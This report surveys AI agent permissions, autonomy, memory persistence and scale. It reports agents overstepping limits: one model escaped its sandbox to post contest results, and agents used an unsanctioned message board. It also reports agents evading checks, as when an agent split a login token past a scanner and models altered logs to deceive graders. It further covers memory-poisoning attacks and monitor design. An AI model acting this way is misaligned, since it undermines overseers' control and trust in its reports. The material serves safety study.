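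Users who keep approval prompts turned on approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic tested attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who weren't told what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people who have approved dozens of prompts stop reading them.

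The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026, partly because of this result.

The study probably exaggerates how careless programmers are with their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study and would have lost nothing if a database were deleted. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

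The classifier isn't a complete solution either. It catches 89% of dangerous commands, so about one in nine gets through. An earlier version missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic found that in the missed cases, the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without realizing that the agent would overwrite the project's history to do it. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing changes to critical systems themselves.

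People are much more critical of larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands, because a plan gives them more to disagree with. Asking for approval only when the user has a real choice to make may therefore give better oversight than asking about every command.

### How much autonomy users give agents

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person's involvement, and it is distinct from affordances. An agent with powerful tools has little autonomy if a person checks every step. But when a user waives an approval, the agent can take that action without asking permission.

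Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length of the longest one in a thousand changed much more, rising from under 25 minutes in the fall of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026 before declining somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them, and that users' habits and the product were also changing.

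Users become more permissive with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be reasonable for edits they can undo, but it doesn't help when an action does its damage before anyone can react.

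To look beyond coding, Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models.

| Measure | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| Agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| Action appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

These figures are reassuring on the whole, although 0.8% of a sample that size is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic saw each action in isolation and couldn't tell, for example, whether a trade was real or simulated. It also couldn't see safeguards that its customers applied later, so actual oversight may be higher.

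All of this evidence comes from one developer, and nearly half of the actions in the sample were software engineering. The measurements also give little information about which capabilities an agent can reach. For example, one agent might run for 45 minutes with no way out of its sandbox, while another might need only seconds to use a password it shouldn't have found.

### Agents inside AI companies

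Customers' agents work on customers' machines, but an AI company's own agents work next to its model weights, its training code and some of the world's largest collections of chips. Outsiders knew very little about these internal agents' permissions until METR, an evaluation nonprofit, examined them at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines whether agents used inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The report covers February 16 to March 16 and groups its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers), and shared private information about how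 it used and monitored AI.

Much of the opportunity came from ordinary permissions. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent working for an employee can usually use that employee's normal tools, including those for starting jobs on the company's cloud computers, so it may be able to do most of what a research scientist there can do. Model weights, among the most valuable assets, were an exception at Anthropic and OpenAI. Two people had to approve access to them, so an agent with one employee's permissions would have had to persuade someone else. As of May 2026, not every leading developer was known to have such a rule. METR also found weaknesses in the companies' monitoring, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a pilot stress test at OpenAI uncovered several more by October.

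METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The agents' poor judgment was a large part of the reason. When progress was easy to check, they could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Generous affordances don't make up for such weaknesses. 80,000 Hours reports another test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in any of four runs. METR expected these limits to weaken, and predicted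 that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, so its finding may not describe the agents in use at the end of 2026.

METR found that agents facing very hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. This motive is more mundane than an ambition to take over the company, but it is reason enough to take more computing power, which helps with almost any task. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

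METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from anonymous participating companies. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent overstepped its task and tried to conceal something. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

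The list can't show how common such behavior is. METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects what Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. A Claude Opus 4.7 grader placed the incidents within METR's severity tiers, and seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself. There may be more serious incidents that companies didn't report or notice. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for companies to track incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

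The companies also had considerable control over the assessment. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information, and they could redact or anonymize what they had shared. METR explicitly mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. But the companies had no right to approve the final publication, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. Redactions would tend to hide bad news, so the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible seems more reliable than the finding that robust ones were not.

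### The Binance theft

Excessive permissions are also dangerous when the agent does exactly what its user asks, because the user may be an attacker. The hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 used one of the exchange's own AI tools during the attack.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the hackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September they posed as a nonexistent company and approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews, they sent a coding test that contained malware.

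On October 20 the hackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes and then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation.

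"The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI," said Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. "It is that the victim did." The rest was familiar and did not require a model: a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

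Binance's co-CEO Yi He has since suggested that AI may have contributed less directly. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports Yi He saying that the exchange had loosened some permissions while introducing AI that year. *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, adds that Yi He thought the theft might be linked to overly broad access granted during the introduction of internal AI tools. If so, the weakness Segal counts as familiar could itself have come from adopting AI, even if no model did anything its user hadn't asked for. Binance now plans to restrict employees to the information their jobs require. As of late November, the final technical cause remained unknown, so it was too early to tell whether tighter permissions for the AI tool would have stopped the theft.

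## Persistence: what carries over from one run to the next

Persistence is how much state an agent carries from one run to the next, whereas its permissions determine what it can do within a run. Suppose two assistants can both read a user's email and book restaurants, but only one keeps notes between runs. If the user mentions a nut allergy in March, the assistant with notes can still allow for it in June. Its notes can also preserve a mistake or a false claim that a stranger planted.

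*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, breaks this process into two operations. Before session *t*, the system searches its existing memory for anything relevant to the new request, *x*ₜ, and retrieves the context *c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ). After the session, it updates its memory using the session's record, *τ*ₜ, so that *M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ). Here *ρ* and *U* stand for whatever methods of retrieving and writing a product uses. One session can affect a later one through this route only if the system writes something down and later retrieves it.

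### Where state survives

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes three layers of memory in a chatbot. The weights hold a compressed version of the training data. The context holds the conversation and anything else the product puts in the prompt. Logs, profiles and documents sit outside the model, and the product inserts parts of them into later prompts. The paper therefore rejects both the belief that a chatbot learns from every conversation and the belief that it remembers nothing. Calling a model "stateless" means only that its weights stay fixed during ordinary use.

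Agents can leave state in more places than chatbots can, because they have tools.

| Place | What survives | Who can read it | What a reset removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text of the current run | The running instance, and usually its user | A new session starts without any of it |
| Summary of earlier context | Whatever the summary kept | The instance that continues the work | A new session starts without it |
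| Memory files and databases | Notes, user profiles, saved procedures | Later instances working for the same user or project | Nothing, until someone deletes the entries |
| Stores shared between agents | Messages, files, partial results | Every agent that can reach the store | Nothing, if only one agent restarts |
| Artifacts in the environment | Accounts, files, scheduled jobs, published code | Anyone with access to that system | Nothing, until someone finds and undoes each one |
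| Updated weights | Facts, skills and habits | Every instance of the new version can use them, but nobody can read them as text | Everything learned since the saved copy that the developer restores |

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original ChatGPT had a context window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, while some newer models accept over a million tokens. A conversation can now last for weeks without the model losing access to its beginning. But the model's internal working state typically disappears when the computation ends, according to the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), so anything meant to last must be stored elsewhere.

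A scheduled job is an unusual kind of state because it can act without a model. If an agent schedules a script to delete old files every night, the script keeps running after the agent shuts down. Erasing the agent's notes would not stop the script and would make its origin harder to trace.

### Duration and perseverance

Recent incident reports use "persistence" in a different sense, to mean a model's habit of trying again when earlier models would have given up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) uses the word this way, as does OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. CyberScoop quotes a passage from the technical report that describes the main model involved as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". Perseverance is a clearer name for this trait.

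In one of OpenAI's examples, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. This took perseverance but no memory of an earlier run.

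Persistence is different from how long a run lasts. If an agent works for ten hours on a machine that its operator then wipes, almost nothing carries over to the next run. A job that runs for one minute each morning has much more persistence if it reads the previous day's notes. A time limit would stop the ten-hour agent but hardly affect the morning job. To control that job, someone would have to check or delete its notes.

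### What saved progress is worth

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and an agent succeeds at each step with probability 0.8. If the agent saves its progress, it only has to retry the step that failed. Each step then takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, and the whole plan takes 25. If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the plan takes about 429 step attempts on average, or 17 times as many.

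For *k* steps with success probability *p*, the expected number of attempts is *k*/*p* with saved progress and (*p*^−*k* − 1)/(1 − *p*) with restarts. To derive the restart formula, let *E*ₖ be the expected number of attempts for *k* steps. The agent needs *E*ₖ₋₁ attempts to reach the last step and one more to try it, and it does this 1/*p* times on average. So *E*ₖ = (*E*ₖ₋₁ + 1)/*p*, starting from *E*₀ = 0, and solving this gives the formula.

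| Chance of success per step | Every step saved | Progress saved every five steps | Restart after any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25 | 41 | 429 |
| 0.95 | 21 | 23 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 21 | 22 |

Even occasional saving gives most of the benefit. An agent that fails 20% of its steps can finish in 41 step attempts if it saves just three times along the way. The table also suggests that forced resets will become a weaker safeguard as agents improve. Wiping an agent's state after every failure makes a harmful 20-step plan take 17 times as long if the agent fails 20% of its steps, but only about 10% longer if it fails 1%.

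Both formulas assume that every step has the same chance of success, that attempts are independent, that restarting has no extra cost, and that the agent notices each failure at once. Real tasks don't fit all of these assumptions. An agent that records why an attempt failed may do better the next time, so saved progress could be worth more than the formulas suggest. If a step is impossible for the agent, retrying it won't help. And if the agent doesn't notice a mistake, it may save the mistake as progress and build on it, in which case a restart would have been better.

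### What summaries leave out

When an agent's context window is nearly full, the software around it usually has a model summarize the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. Engineers call this context compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tested five compaction methods on long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. Forcing compaction earlier or later made little difference to scores for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to test. The agents could still reread their work because their files remained on disk.

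Agents rebuilding a program were given three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet and don't submit unoriginal work. The rules were only in the agents' context. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary, and about two after the tenth. In logs of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

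*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The summary produced by compaction omits that instruction and describes the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often models break rules after compaction. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then some harmless work, then a request that would break the rule. None broke it while the full text was in context, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of trials. To check the cause, Chen gave one model the same summary with and without the rule. The violation rate was 0% with the rule and 60% without it.

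The 30% figure is probably too high for most products, because Chen set a tight limit on the summary's length. In a separate test, raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. Rules placed in the protected system prompt also survived. Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for actions the models had learned in training to refuse, such as deleting a live database. An agent can keep nearly all its progress after a summary but lose the rules on how it may finish the task. Putting the rule back after each summary took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero.

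### Memory that agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, then compared the advice models gave with and without information about each student. Adding a memory profile, a short description built from the chats, raised excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

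A summary of a past conversation may do more harm than the conversation itself. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They then asked models a related question, giving them either the whole conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. On moral questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without any history, the model switched to the user's wrong answer 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation and 41.2% of the time with notes from a memory system called Mem0. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

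Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that the notes record what the user believed but leave out the assistant's correction. Their other results fit this explanation. When the user accepted the correction during the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user had been right from the start, the notes led the models to correct 72–87% of their wrong answers on moral questions. Memory seems to push the model towards whatever it contains, which is useful when the contents are true.

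Some agents also decide what to remember. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 1,600 tasks with each of 16 models on two agent platforms. A user made a questionable claim in one chat, and the agent answered questions in a new chat with only its own notes carried over. Its answers relied on the claim 68.1% of the time if it had saved the claim and 35.6% if it hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the claim in more authoritative terms than the user had used.

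The agents chose what to save, so part of the gap may come from claims they would have accepted anyway. But editing the saved notes also changed the answers. In tests with the model MiniMax-M3, it cut failures from 36.3% to 30.3% on one platform and worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. Newer models also failed much less often. On the same platform, GPT-5.5 failed 71% of the time and GPT-6 Sol failed 15% of the time.

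### Long conversations and delusions

A chatbot that keeps agreeing with a person who is losing touch with reality can do serious harm. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of real conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and recorded how other models answered. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

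More conversation history can make some models less safe and others safer. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models none, part or all of a 116-turn conversation in which a fictional user came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly as the longer history gave them more evidence that something was wrong. They sometimes took responsibility for earlier replies that had encouraged the delusion.

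*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic et al., 2026) found similar variety among 15 models sent the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the user's experiences as a possible mental health problem on day 3, while four models never did. Models that recognized the problem didn't always give good advice. GPT-5.1 Instant, for example, recognized it consistently from day 21 but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot.

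These experiments replayed or scripted the user's side, so they can't show how a real person would have responded to a better answer. They also mostly tested memory within one conversation. According to Stanford's project page for *DelusionEval*, the replays omitted memory from other conversations and may therefore understate the problem in real products.

Removing a product's memory feature wouldn't stop every user from restoring continuity, because some store the state themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that participants invented rituals and coded messages to carry the memory of "their" chatbot into new sessions.

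### False and hostile memories

A malicious web page can mislead an assistant that reads it, but the effect normally ends with the session. If the assistant saves a false claim from the page to memory, the claim can influence later sessions even when nobody opens the page. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with documents designed to plant false information about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand.

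Models differ greatly in how often they store false memories. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 meant to influence an agent's actions. Once retrieved, a false memory led to the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations across models. The full attack, from reading the document to acting on the memory, succeeds less often because each stage can fail. When a separate program managed memory, the full attack worked in 41.0–73.9% of the tests of conversational behavior.

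*AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, found that contaminated memory was a severe threat to most of the models it covered. Many agents seemed to trust anything they retrieved from memory. Recording each note's source would help, because an agent could then give less weight to a "preference" from a web page than to one the user typed.

### Drift

An agent's behavior can also worsen without an attacker. Some agents store records of successful tasks and consult them later. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term "memory misevolution" for the unsafe habits that can result. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B before and after it accumulated such a memory. Its refusals of harmful requests fell by 45%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A record of successes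 probably contains few refusals, which might teach an agent that it should always proceed.

Agents can pick up drift from one another's records too. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximize profit. Recent models held to this goal under pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. Testing a model from a clean start could therefore miss how it behaves when it inherits unfinished work.

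There is less evidence from long-running real systems. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success for groups of agents that drift, but the figure comes from a simulation and depends on its designers' assumptions. OpenAI's account of its long-running model is more direct, though it gives no rate. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay aligned for longer.

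### Models that keep learning

Updating a model's weights after training would let it learn without consulting notes. The traditional obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained six models on text published after their original training data ended. Five of the six also became more accurate on questions about the earlier period, so forgetting was not the main problem at that scale.

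*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught models from the Qwen3 family 20 facts in sequence and checked whether they could still use the earlier ones. Even when a model stopped using a fact, the probabilities it assigned to words sometimes still showed a trace of it. A model that no longer mentions a fact may therefore still retain it, which makes weights an awkward place to store anything that might later need deleting.

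No single method handles every kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning during use (adjusting the weights in response to rewards) adapted best to changed facts, but it was sensitive to unreliable rewards. Compressing the context saved resources but did little to help models learn new tasks.

Changing the weights also undermines earlier safety tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this "loss of certification", because every test report and approval refers to one particular file. If a company tests a model in January and the model learns from customers every day, by June the January results no longer describe the model in use. External notes can change behavior too, but people can at least read them.

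### Memory for oversight

Persistent records also help people supervise agents. In another of OpenAI's examples, a scanner blocked an agent from sending a login token, so the agent split the token in two and joined the pieces later. A monitor that checks each action separately might approve every step. OpenAI now uses a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved.

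Developers can also search old transcripts for behavior they weren't looking for at the time. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of millions of training and evaluation runs for similar behavior. It found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to deceive automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors used. Agents benefit from being able to edit their working memory, but a log is good evidence only if the agent can't edit it.

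Keeping more records increases privacy risks. *Six misconceptions about large language models* attributes many of these risks to logs, profiles and other external stores, and a company that keeps every transcript for safety reviews also keeps whatever its users confided. The company could reduce the risk by limiting who can read the records and deleting them after a fixed period, although deleting them too soon might destroy evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

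### Whether a stateless model stays stateless

The model that escaped its sandbox to publish a contest entry had found a better way to schedule training. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. Opus had read the submission and used its method. The two models came from different developers and shared no memory system, but the discovery passed from one to the other through a public website.

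The agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated more directly, through an unsanctioned "message board" (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*) that outlived individual agents. Even a chatbot without tools can pass information to a later session if a user saves its answer in a document and shares that document with the new session a month later.

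"Stateless" can accurately describe a model whose weights don't change, but it rarely describes a model in use together with its surroundings. The connection between runs may still be weak, because most answers stay in private chats, and a later instance would have to find an earlier one's output and have a reason to use it. An operator who wants to fully reset an agent has to check everywhere it could write, and that list grows with every tool and permission the agent receives.

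## Scale: how many copies run

A false note in an agent's memory misleads only the agents that read it, but a flaw in a model's weights is present in every copy. The harm from such a flaw depends on scale, but people use "scale" to mean at least five quantities.

The number of users is the most familiar measure of scale. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The number of simultaneous instances is how many copies run at one moment. It can be far lower than the number of users, since most of them aren't using the model at any given moment, or far higher if one engineer starts a thousand agents. Speed per instance is how many tokens each copy generates per second. Total tokens measure all the text that passes through a model over a period. Traffic through Google's APIs had reached nearly 32 billion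 tokens a minute. The developer's figures leave out copies that run outside its control, from downloaded or stolen weights.

A model can run at very large scale with no users. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes about four weeks of reinforcement learning in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, about 40 a second, on roughly 10,500 chips.

### Estimating the number of copies

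A simple formula estimates how many copies a set of chips can run at once:

copies = usable operations per second / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. In many large models, they are a small fraction of the total. The factor of 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition that each active parameter takes per token (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). Usable operations are the chips' rated speed multiplied by utilization, the share of that speed they achieve in practice.

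Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, and gets 20% utilization. That gives it 2 × 10¹⁹ usable operations per second. A copy of a model with 200 billion active parameters, running at 50 tokens per second, needs 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 50 = 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the company can run one million copies at once.

The estimate's accuracy depends on its inputs. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumed utilization of 5% to 30%, which would give 250,000 to 1.5 million copies in the example. The example's chip speed is modest, at about half the Nvidia H100's rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for 8-bit arithmetic, as listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

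### Memory and long contexts

The formula accounts for arithmetic but not memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch stored numbers. To generate a token, the chips must read the model's weights and the instance's cache, a working record of everything in its context. One reading of the weights can serve hundreds of instances, but each instance has its own cache, which grows with its context.

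Epoch AI calculated how the number of instances of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, affects the total output of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and a context of 8,500 tokens adds about 0.28 gigabytes per instance. In this idealized calculation, total output rises until about 870 instances are running, after which additional instances only slow one another down. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, output stops rising at about 130 instances.

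Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could have generated together at the end of 2025, after adjusting for real-world inefficiencies. The total was 20 billion tokens per second when each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when it had 128,000. Epoch AI assumed that every user gets at least 35 tokens per second, so the chips could have run at most 570 million copies with the shorter input and 14 million with the longer one, a 40-fold difference. Agents tend to have long contexts, so the number of agents a company can run may be much closer to the low end than the formula implies.

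A company can also run fewer copies at higher speed. The million copies in the example could in theory become 100,000 copies running ten times as fast. The number would be lower in practice, because faster generation usually means that fewer instances share each reading of the weights. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models how speed relates to cost per token, including the time chips spend passing data to one another.

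### Reusing the training compute

Because training a model takes so much more computation than running one copy, a company that has just finished training one already has the chips to run a great many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky imagines a future system with human-level abilities that takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. Dividing the two gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, more than a thousand times Google's workforce.

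The result is in copy-years, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If the chips took a year to train the model, they could run about 300 million copies at a time, compared with 1.2 billion if they took three months.

Karnofsky's figures are for a much larger training run than today's models need. By a common approximation, training takes 6 operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as generating a token. The computation used to train a model on 30 trillion tokens (an illustrative figure) could therefore generate 90 trillion. One copy running at 50 tokens per second would take about 57,000 years to generate that many. If training took three months, the same hardware could run about 230,000 copies at once. That is thousands of times fewer than in Karnofsky's scenario, but still a large workforce available on the day training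 ends.

Developers also own or rent far more chips than a single training run uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and split its computing power that year about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. With the same model and utilization as before, the formula gives about 17 million copies for each half. Switching the research half to inference would therefore double the number of copies without any new chips. Long contexts could reduce both figures substantially.

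Forecasts for 2027 are in the same range. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that a leading company would run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power.

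Switching from training to running copies may also be easier than it sounds, because modern training already involves running many copies. During Beam's reinforcement learning, about four to five chips generated attempts for every chip that updated the weights.

### Rare behavior becomes common

If a model does something dangerous once in a million requests, a safety test with 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of catching it. In a product that answers a billion requests a day, the model will do it about 1,000 times daily. The arithmetic is the same as for malicious users, but here every user may be honest.

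In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict these failures from small tests. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behavior on any one try, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. A request that a model nearly always refuses may still work one time in 10,000. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger sample of requests will usually include some with even higher probabilities.

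They found that each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability moves towards zero by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests elicits the behavior 1 time in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 elicits it 1 time in 1,000. The logarithm has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives −2.25 and then −1.69, so the worst of 10,000 requests should elicit the behavior about 1 time in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 50. A developer could make this forecast from a test in which the model never misbehaved.

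To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all their test sizes, they underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safe when it isn't.

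A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the forecasts cover at most a thousand times as many requests as the test. A developer that tests 1,000 requests could make a forecast for a million, but large products receive billions a day. The method also assumes that test requests resemble real ones, but real attackers change their approach when something fails. The method is probably most useful as a warning system, because a high forecast gives the developer good reason to delay release, while a low one is only weak evidence that release is safe.

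### Errors that copies share

The number of failures also depends on whether copies fail separately or together. For example, 1,000 copies might each fail at a task 1% of the time.

| | Failures are independent | All copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one copy fails | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance that at least 100 copies fail | Practically zero | 1% |
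| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

If one failure is enough for a disaster, independent copies are more dangerous because at least one will almost certainly fail, but if the system can absorb a few failures and not hundreds, copies that fail together are more dangerous. A bank, for instance, can handle ten bad loan decisions out of 1,000, but perhaps not 1,000 out of 1,000.

Real copies fall in between, because they have identical weights but see different contexts, and most products add some randomness to their answers. A shared flaw also has one advantage, since a developer who finds it can fix every copy it controls with one update.

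Using models from different companies may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs drawn from more than 350 models. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on right answers. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong options. On another set with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

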